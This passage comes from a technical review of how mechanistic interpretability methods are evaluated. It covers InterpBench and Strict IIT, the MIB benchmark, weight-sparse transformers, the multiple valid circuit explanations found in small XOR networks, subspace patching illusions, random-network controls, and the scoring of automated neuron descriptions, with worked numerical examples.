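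The training method extends interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers first assign each variable of the program to a component of the network. In the running-fraction model, is_x belongs to the first MLP layer and frac_prevs to one of the heads in the second layer. During training, they replace a variable's value in the program with its value on another input, make the matching replacement in the network, and penalise any difference between the program's output and the network's.

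Suppose the input is "x a c x" and the other input is "a a x c", whose marks are 0, 0, 1, 0. If the program uses these marks in place of those for "x a c x", it outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. The network must give the same output when the activations of its first MLP layer are replaced with those from "a a x c". A network that marked the "x" tokens in some other component would fail, even if it always computed the right fractions without the replacement.

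Ordinary IIT never intervenes on components that have no assigned variable, so these can take over part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues' version, Strict IIT, adds a penalty for this. Write b for the original input, s for the other input, V for a variable of the program and U for a component outside the circuit. The training then reduces three losses:

- **Interchange loss** compares the program's output on b, with V taken from s, to the network's output on b, with V's component taken from s.
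- **Strictness loss** compares the correct output for b to the network's output on b, with U taken from s. It is low only if replacing U leaves the answer correct.
- **Behaviour loss** compares the correct output for b to the network's output without any intervention.

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until they passed every replacement test on the validation data. The strictness loss still allows components outside the circuit to add a constant to the output. The training also does not determine how a component computes its variable, since a head could do so through where it attends, what it copies, or both. The ground truth therefore covers which component carries which variable, but not the weights inside each component.

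### Whether the known circuits are really there

Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of single components outside the circuit with activations from another input. This often changed the output of models trained with ordinary IIT. In models trained with Strict IIT, replacing the worst component changed 9 per cent of outputs, and replacing most components changed none. Using each component's average activation instead gave similar results.

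In a model that tracks the balance of opening and closing tokens, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the components outside the circuit at once, each with its average, which is close to the faithfulness test that Wang and colleagues used for IOI. Accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. In the running-fraction model, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 84 per cent stayed within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues suspect that so many replacements push the activations outside their normal range. It may also matter that training had disturbed only one outside component at a time. When they trained the 69 models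 added later, they replaced outside components jointly, each with a 50 per cent chance of being included, which discourages components from acting as backups for each other. Either a circuit that is correct by design can do badly on a common faithfulness test, or the training did not fully install the design.

To measure realism, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks and compared them with the artificial ones. On the running-fraction task, the KL divergence between the artificial and ordinary models' weight distributions was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the Strict IIT model. They also ran ACDC on each kind of model and recorded how accuracy changed as it removed more components. The correlation with the ordinary transformers was 0.57 for compiled models and 0.80 for Strict IIT models. IIT without the strictness penalty scored slightly better on both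 measures, with 0.12 and 0.86, so the penalty may make models somewhat less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues think the differences are too small to say. The ordinary transformers in this comparison were tiny networks trained on toy tasks, so they were very different from language models.

### How circuit discovery methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues knew the correct edges, so they could score five methods on the 16 models. ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) did best, with no significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts of a model to keep, ranked third when applied to edges and fourth when applied to whole components. Plain attribution patching came last.

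Earlier tests on human-analysed circuits had ranked the methods differently. Conmy and colleagues had found subnetwork probing about as good as ACDC, and Syed and colleagues had found plain attribution patching better than ACDC on two circuits out of three. The new ranking is based on a better answer key, but plain attribution patching's poor result may reflect how the models were made more than how well the method would do on GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores, and plain attribution patching multiplies by a gradient.

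### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used both kinds of standard. They trained one InterpBench-style model with a known IOI circuit, where they could score a method's edges against the right answer. They also used four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For these models they measured only faithfulness:

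f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to an altered prompt, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues calculated f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. They summarised the resulting curve by the circuit performance ratio (CPR), ∫ f dk, and the circuit-model distance (CMD), ∫ |1 − f| dk, where k is the share of edges in the circuit.

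A perfect match with the model gives a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If f were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2, which is better than a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.2, which is worse. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help with a task, while CMD is suited to trying to explain everything the model does on the task, including the effects of components that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers.

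The table compares some of the methods on IOI. "Swapped" means a method replaces activations with those from an altered prompt. The two versions of EAP-IG differ in whether they vary the model's inputs or the activations at each layer. Information flow routes use no intervention and keep an edge if the vector one component writes is similar to the vector the next one reads.

| Method | Known circuit: area under the curve (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: CMD (lower is better) |
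|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge, swapped | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, swapped | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, swapped | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG on activations, swapped | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG on inputs did best on average across all the tasks and models. But the first column agrees poorly with the other two. On the known circuit, information flow routes did as well as EAP-IG on inputs, yet they were barely better than random on Qwen-2.5. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are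 ablated together. Reversing its ranking of the edges would have scored 0.72, which neither suggestion explains very well.

The faithfulness scores have their own bias, which Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. They evaluated circuits by swapping in activations from altered prompts, which gave an advantage to methods that did the same. Attribution patching with average activations looks about ten times worse than the version with swapped activations on GPT-2 small, but slightly better on the known circuit. With only one known circuit, it is hard to tell which of these two results is more misleading.

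In a second part of MIB, researchers propose a causal model of a task, find features that might carry one of its variables, and swap those features between two inputs. They then count how often the network's output matches the causal model's. For example, if 17 + 25 took its carried digit from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns its features with help from the causal model, generally did best. SAE features did no better than single neurons. For the variable that stores the position of the right answer in easy science questions, Gemma-2 matched the causal model 76 per cent of the time with distributed alignment search, 63 per cent with neurons and 54 per cent with SAE features, averaged over layers.

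This is evidence against using SAEs to find variables that people specify in advance. But the causal models are guesses about natural networks. Every method did poorly on the carried digit, and Mueller and colleagues say the networks may not contain such a variable. That explanation would be easy to rule out in a compiled network.

### What carries over to natural networks

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, since these models will always be simpler than real ones. Gupta and colleagues make a similar case for InterpBench, which they describe as a worst-case analysis. They argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in such small models will not give faithful results in leading language models.

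This argument assumes that natural networks are at least as hard in every way that affects the method. That is usually plausible, because each InterpBench model runs one short algorithm on very few components. But the training may have created the difficulty with small gradients, and exact patching failed on MIB's known circuit while doing well on GPT-2 small. Lindner and colleagues also warn that some methods might rely on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. A failure should count heavily against a method only after someone has checked that a quirk of the artificial network didn't cause it.

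Success is weaker evidence. Natural networks can have backups, as GPT-2 small does for its name movers. The strictness loss trains artificial networks to keep the computation inside the assigned components, so their circuits can serve as ground truth. But a method that always overlooks backups could then get a perfect score, because there should be none to find. So could a method that misses mechanisms spread thinly over hundreds of components. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not represent larger models, and they did not test SAEs because their models have too few features.

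A hypothetical example shows how failing a test on artificial networks can be stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose half of all methods work on natural networks, and 95 per cent of these pass the test, as do 60 per cent of the other methods. A pass then raises the probability that a method works from 50 to 61 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 11 per cent. If quirks of the artificial networks make 20 per cent of the working methods fail instead of 5, a failure lowers it only to 33 per cent.

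More realistic test cases would help with both problems. Gupta and colleagues suggest training each model to run many circuits at once. Planting a behaviour in a full-sized language model would be even more realistic, but researchers would not know the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

### Language models trained with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero but did not prescribe any program. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

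They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary, dense models of similar ability.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. An early MLP layer computes two values at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which kind of closing mark the model predicts.

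Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list too early. The intact model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The choice of ablation can't easily explain this success, because the prediction was about how the intact model behaves on new inputs.

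These circuits are still not ground truth in the way a Tracr program is. Gao and colleagues found them by pruning, then spent about a day of manual work on each of three chosen because they looked simple. The evidence is of the same kind as for the IOI circuit, but the network is much easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which was not the case in dense models.

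Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to reach the level of leading systems. To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second example, about ending a line of code with a colon, worked less well. Gao and colleagues think that sparse and dense models may share circuit patterns, but their evidence is preliminary and consists of little more than the finding that both kinds of model predict mostly the same tokens poorly.

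## Small networks in which every candidate circuit was counted

Researchers who score a method against the IOI circuit assume that the behaviour has one right explanation, even if the published circuit gets it slightly wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks so small that a computer could list their possible circuits.

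Identifiability is an idea from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine a single set of values for its parameters. In this study, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers use to judge explanations. The study fixed the behaviour and the kind of explanation in advance, so two explanations could not differ merely because they answered different questions.

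The networks were small MLPs that computed logic functions of two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. The main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to identify the simpler logic gates the network computed on the way to XOR and the neurons that computed them.

### Searching for circuits and searching for algorithms

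Méloux and colleagues followed two strategies from the literature. In the first, they looked for a circuit and then interpreted it. They ran every subnetwork with all other neurons and connections deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A reading was valid if a threshold on the neuron's activation separated the cases where the gate outputs 1 from those where it outputs 0, and if it was consistent with the readings of the neurons feeding into it.

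In the second strategy, they chose a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions, the same paired swaps that Gupta and colleagues used to train InterpBench. A match counted only if the formula and the network gave the same output after the swap for every pair of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network. Each had about 536 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543. With the second strategy, they tried only two formulas. Both fitted perfectly, and they found 159 ways to assign the formulas' intermediate values to neurons.

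Some of these differences are trivial. Circuits did not have to be minimal, so the same circuit with and without a spare connection counts as two. Other differences are contradictions. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In half of them, a certain neuron in the first hidden layer computes "not both", and in the other half it computes "neither". The neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are 1. If activations above −0.003 count as true, the neuron computes "not both". If only those above 0.321 count, it computes "neither".

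An interchange intervention could rule out at least one of these readings. If the neuron computes "not both", its activation from an input with a single 1 should have the same effect as its activation from an input with no 1s. If it computes "neither", the single-1 activation should have the same effect as the activation from an input with two 1s. Both predictions can hold only if the neuron has no effect. But the first strategy never required this test.

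### Two accounts of XOR that pass every swap

Interchange interventions can also leave more than one explanation standing. Consider an invented network whose first hidden layer has three neurons. Two of them, a and b, copy the inputs, and the third responds when both inputs are 1:

c = max(0, A + B − 1)

The second hidden layer has two neurons, u = max(0, a − c) and v = max(0, b − c). The output is u + v, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

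| A, B | a | b | c | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher might say that the network computes "at least one" (in a and b together) and "both" (in c), and outputs 1 if "at least one" is true and "both" is false. Another might say that it computes "only A" (in u) and "only B" (in v), and outputs 1 if either is true.

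One test of the "both" variable runs the network on 1, 1 but gives c its value from 0, 0. With c at 0 and u and v both at 1, the output is 2, which counts as 1. The first researcher's formula also gives 1, because "at least one" is still true and "both" has become false. One test of "only A" runs the network on 1, 0 but gives u its value from 0, 0. The output drops to 0, as the second researcher's formula implies. Each of the four variables has 16 such tests, one for each pair of inputs, and the network passes all 64.

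Here a fuller account contains both of the others. The network detects when both inputs are 1, uses that to cancel each input, and adds up what is left. The shorter accounts still lead to different expectations about what happens when a unit fails. If c stops working, the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and the second researcher's account leaves out c. If u stops working, the network misses A alone but still recognises B alone, which would surprise the first researcher.

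### What happened in larger networks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between formulas and neurons from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. These figures leave out networks where the search found nothing. The true totals are probably higher, since the search skipped the densest circuits.

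Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which must fit many tasks into the same weights. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. If its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209.

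Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. Their circuit criterion was also more lenient than Wang and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit. The counts therefore show that more than one explanation can meet these criteria, but not how many would pass every test a careful researcher might apply.

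### Changing an answer through a pathway the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a related problem with subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Their simplest example has one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies x to the output through h₃. h₁ doesn't affect the output, and h₂ would, but it is 0 for every input. Suppose x is 1 and we patch from a run where x is 5, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output, which is 2h₂ + h₃, becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives when x is 5, even though the patch left h₃ unchanged. The patch used the difference between the inputs recorded in h₁ to activate h₂, which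 the network never normally uses.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched both the activations of an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had not found important and the running total to which all components add their outputs. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and how often the model then chose the wrong one.

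| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole activation of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. It should make no difference, but removing it eliminates most of the effect. Such parts are easy to find because the output weights map at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. The direction in the running total, by contrast, works about as well without its disconnected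 part.

Makelov et al. (2023) call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the test for an illusion would rule out good explanations. In the three-neuron network, h₃ is the obvious right answer, but they calculate that patching it without its disconnected part changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

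That calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, gives an output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, since describing the hidden layer in rotated coordinates would swap the directions' roles.

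The argument about GPT-2 is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a job, so one that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The most informative comparison seems to be the whole-layer patch, which gives the layer exactly the activation it would have had on the other prompt. This patch moves the answer slightly the wrong way, so the layer is not what normally makes GPT-2 switch names, even though patching the direction alone can shift the logit difference.

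Both sides accept that a network can have more than one valid explanation. Wu and colleagues write that sufficiently complex models are likely to have several distinct, fully correct explanations.

### Dead salmons and duplicate pathways

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found what looked like brain activity in response. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by the group behind the XOR experiments, argues that interpretability needs similar controls and proposes running each method on networks with random weights.

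One of its experiments trained probes on BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, which a probe can use. When probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers of the trained network beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, but training may not have put it there.

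A random control cannot help choose between two mechanisms for the same behaviour when a trained network really contains both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that copies its input X to both A and B and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either copy alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle the choice, because the two are the same size and play identical roles.

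If an answer key contains only A, a method that returns only B scores 0 on both precision and recall, even though its circuit is exactly as faithful as the key. The same problem could lower scores against the IOI circuit, since GPT-2 small has backups for its name movers.

More interventions solve the problem in this example. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. Extra tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large model, it is hard to know which tests to run, especially if a second pathway operates only in some contexts.

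### When an overseer can live with several explanations

Some rival explanations are equivalent. In the second XOR network, four of the 56 formulas fitted the neurons. Two of these use the same neurons and differ only in their labels. One uses "at least one" and "not both", and the other uses their opposites, "neither" and "both". Someone who has to judge the model by its internals can accept either.

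The same holds for explanations at different levels of detail, provided that a fuller account contains both and the omitted details do not affect the decision. The two accounts of the invented XOR network meet the first condition, but they fail the second if the overseer needs to know what will happen when c breaks. The readings of one neuron as "not both" and as "neither" fail the first condition.

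Méloux and colleagues mention a more optimistic comparison, with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. But the rival circuits only have to give the same outputs on the tested inputs. They may give different outputs on other inputs, and an overseer usually cares most about situations nobody has tested.

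For a specific purpose, an overseer could accept the pragmatic standard that an explanation need only help people predict and control the model. If patching a direction reliably changes a model's answer on new prompts, it may not matter that the patch works through a pathway the model does not normally use. But the patch's success would not show that the model ordinarily relies on the direction, or that removing the direction would remove the behaviour.

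Stricter criteria are the best answer when a decision depends on the mechanism itself. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, or to give a causal justification for anything it leaves out, because the duplicate pathways show that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough. Researchers would also have to limit how freely they match a formula to activations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing matching methods can in general produce explanations even for random networks.

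An overseer does not always need a single explanation. If every explanation that passes the tests implies that a model will refuse a certain request, it matters little which one is right. In a network with six hidden neurons, someone could list all the explanations that pass and check whether they agree. Nobody can produce such a list for a language model, and agreement among the few explanations researchers have found is much weaker evidence, particularly if they found them all with similar methods.

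## Automatic descriptions of neurons and features

Nobody can describe every part of a language model by hand, since even old models have hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model describe the neurons of another. They also proposed a way to score these descriptions without knowing the correct ones.

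They described GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers. Each neuron has one number as its activation at each token. The procedure for a neuron was:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short text excerpts and record the neuron's activations.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts with the strongest activations and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
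3. Give only the description to a simulator, which was also GPT-4, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token of some other excerpts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The resulting simulation score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and 0 when they have no linear relation to them. Computing it doesn't require an answer key, because anyone can run GPT-2 XL and look up the real activations.

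Most of the scores were low. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and that although over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, most of these neurons were not very interesting. According to *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, only 1.7 per cent of the neurons scored above 0.7. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) tried five ways of presenting the excerpts to GPT-4. They used a weaker simulator, and randomly chosen neurons averaged about 0.12 with all five.

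A description can score low because the neuron responds to several unrelated things, as many neurons do. Bills and colleagues therefore also searched for directions in activation space, adjusting each direction until its description predicted its activation well, according to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). The average score in one layer was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for single neurons. But the search selected directions that were easy to describe, which does not show that GPT-2 XL uses them.

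### A description that is wrong and scores well

Suppose a neuron responds to the word "stop", but only after a negation such as "won't". One description includes the negation, and a second mentions only the word "stop". The table gives invented activations for a five-token text and the activations a simulator would predict from each description.

| | They | won't | stop | the | music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
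| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after a negation" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The real and predicted activations both average 2. The products of their deviations from that average add up to 60, and the squared deviations add up to 48 and 80, so the correlation is 60/√(48 × 80), or 0.97. Both descriptions get this score because they lead to the same predictions.

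A second text, "Please stop the music now", distinguishes the two descriptions. The neuron stays at 0 throughout, but the broader description still predicts 10 at "stop". Over all ten tokens, the correct description scores 0.97 and the broader one 0.62.

The usual test would seldom include such a text. Bills and colleagues scored most descriptions on five excerpts that activated the neuron very strongly and five random ones. For this neuron, the first five would all have "stop" after a negation, because only such text activates it strongly, and the random five would probably not contain "stop" at all. GPT-2 XL has a real neuron of roughly this kind, the "don't stop" neuron. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering it and with first noticing that the automatic descriptions were too broad.

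### Neuron puzzles

The OpenAI team made a small set of tests with known answers by writing 19 neuron puzzles, which are texts with made-up activations that follow a description chosen in advance. Researchers give GPT-4 the texts and activations as if they came from a real neuron, and can then compare its description with the right one.

Lee and colleagues show three of these puzzles with GPT-4's answers. In one, the imaginary neuron responds only to historically inaccurate years. With OpenAI's original prompt, GPT-4 missed the inaccuracy in all three attempts and wrote, for example, that the neuron responds to specific years in historical events. In another, the neuron responds to language about stopping something, but only when that language is negated. GPT-4 also missed the negation in all three attempts with the original prompt. With a simpler prompt, which showed the plain text followed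 by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, GPT-4 answered both puzzles correctly in every attempt.

These examples are hand-picked. Across all 19 puzzles, Lee and colleagues measured how similar each description was to the right one by turning both into vectors and comparing their directions. The average similarity was 0.856 with the original prompt and 0.866 with the simpler one, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Missing the whole point of a puzzle may lower this score very little.

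The puzzles test whether a model can work out a rule from activations, but not whether the rule is related to a network's computation, because the activations don't come from a network.

### Functions whose code is known

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides a much larger answer key of over 2,000 functions. Most are split about evenly between numeric functions, such as ax + b with added noise, and functions that transform strings. The rest imitate parts of a language model. Some of these return a high value for words related to a concept, such as winter sports, and others map countries to capitals or gemstones to colours. Many have an irregularity, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

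A language model had to describe each function from its inputs and outputs alone. In one version it received a fixed set of examples, and in another it acted as an agent and chose its own inputs. Schwettmann and colleagues graded the model's code for a function by running it and comparing the results with the true ones. To grade descriptions in words, they had a second language model choose which of three input–output pairs fitted the description. The other two pairs came from different functions, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

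GPT-4 did best of the four models. The table gives its success rates.

| Functions | Graded on | Agent | Fixed examples | Agent given examples first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code | 0.33 | – | – |
| Strings | Code | 0.23 | – | – |
| Strings | Words | 0.82 | – | – |
| Concepts | Words | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Facts | Words | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 is out of date, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest. But the two rows for strings cover the same functions and the same agent, and changing the grading method raised the success rate from 0.23 to 0.82. A lenient comparison can hide an error even when the correct answer is known. For example, one of the functions reverses a word and replaces "a" with "b", which turns "apple" into "elppb". A grader who had read only "reverses the word" would still choose "elppb" over the outputs of two unrelated functions, such as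 "APPLE" and "appld", even though the description omits the replacement.

Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the descriptions captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details, and that the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. The local details may be what matters to someone checking a model for rare misbehaviour.

### False alarms, missed cases and causal effects

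In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took OpenAI's descriptions of real neurons in GPT-2 XL literally. On this reading, a neuron described as "days of the week" should activate on every day of the week and on nothing else.

The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The neurons activated on 64 per cent of these phrases (the precision). The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, did not activate on "Thursday" in one test sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them. The descriptions covered only 50 per cent of these phrases (the recall).

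This test is stricter than the simulation score, perhaps unfairly, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas a correlation depends mostly on the strong ones. If "days of the week" is read as a description of what activates the neuron most, a faint response to something else does not count against it. The false alarms are harder to excuse, because the neuron did not respond at all.

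Huang and colleagues explain how the simulation score can miss false alarms. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" while its description says "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the simulation score can reveal this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the probability of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. Otherwise, the description nearly always gets a perfect score.

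Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. All of these neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, so the score may still be useful over its full range. However, the result suggests that ranking the top-scoring descriptions by simulation score is pointless.

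Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons have the causal role that their descriptions suggest, by swapping activations between prompts as in earlier work on circuits. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran such tests on numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, for instance by having the model put a verb into the past tense or name a country's capital. They swapped the activations of groups of neurons with similar descriptions, because they found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation could change the answer.

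On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Number neurons did better than random ones, but still much worse than neurons that Huang and colleagues chose because their activations were high on the relevant words and low on others. So the layers did contain neurons with a causal effect on these tasks, and this crude statistical method found them more reliably than GPT-4's descriptions did.

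### Detection and fuzzing

By 2024, much of this work had moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are often easier to describe but far more numerous. Paulo and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, note that the public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models alone would need tens of millions of descriptions. Simulation was too expensive for that. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated in July 2024 that simulating a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700, compared with $125 for either of two simpler tests:

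- **Detection.** A language model reads a feature's description and several texts, and says which of the texts activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating texts per feature, from the weakest activations to the strongest, and 20 random texts that do not activate it.
- **Fuzzing.** The texts have certain words marked, and the language model says whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. In 50 texts the marking was right, and in 20 it was on randomly chosen words.

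A description that gives the right topic but the wrong words could pass detection and fail fuzzing. Using texts with weaker activations also helps, because EleutherAI found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples tended to be too narrow. The average of the two scores correlated with the simulation score at 0.61. EleutherAI treated this correlation as a sanity check, not as evidence that either one is right.

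But neither test is good at catching descriptions that are too broad. Random texts seldom contain "stop", so the description "the word 'stop'" would pass detection almost as easily as the correct description of the neuron in the example above. It would pass fuzzing too, since the random marks would rarely fall on another "stop". EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. When they looked at individual features, they also found that the language model failed to recognise the wrongly marked texts, perhaps because the task was too hard for it.

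In a more demanding test, a language model used each description to write ten new sentences that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 descriptions, the sentences did not activate the feature. Either the descriptions left out some necessary context, or the model that wrote the sentences was not good enough.

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of many models, still offered fuzzing in 2026. In its version, the wrong marks are in texts that do not activate the feature at all. This makes fuzzing more like detection, because a language model can often reject such a text based on its topic, without considering which words are marked.

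### An explainer trained on its own scores

A score that needs no human answers can also be used for training. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce did this in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored them with a simulator, and kept the best one for each neuron. Then they trained GPT-4o mini to produce these best descriptions directly.

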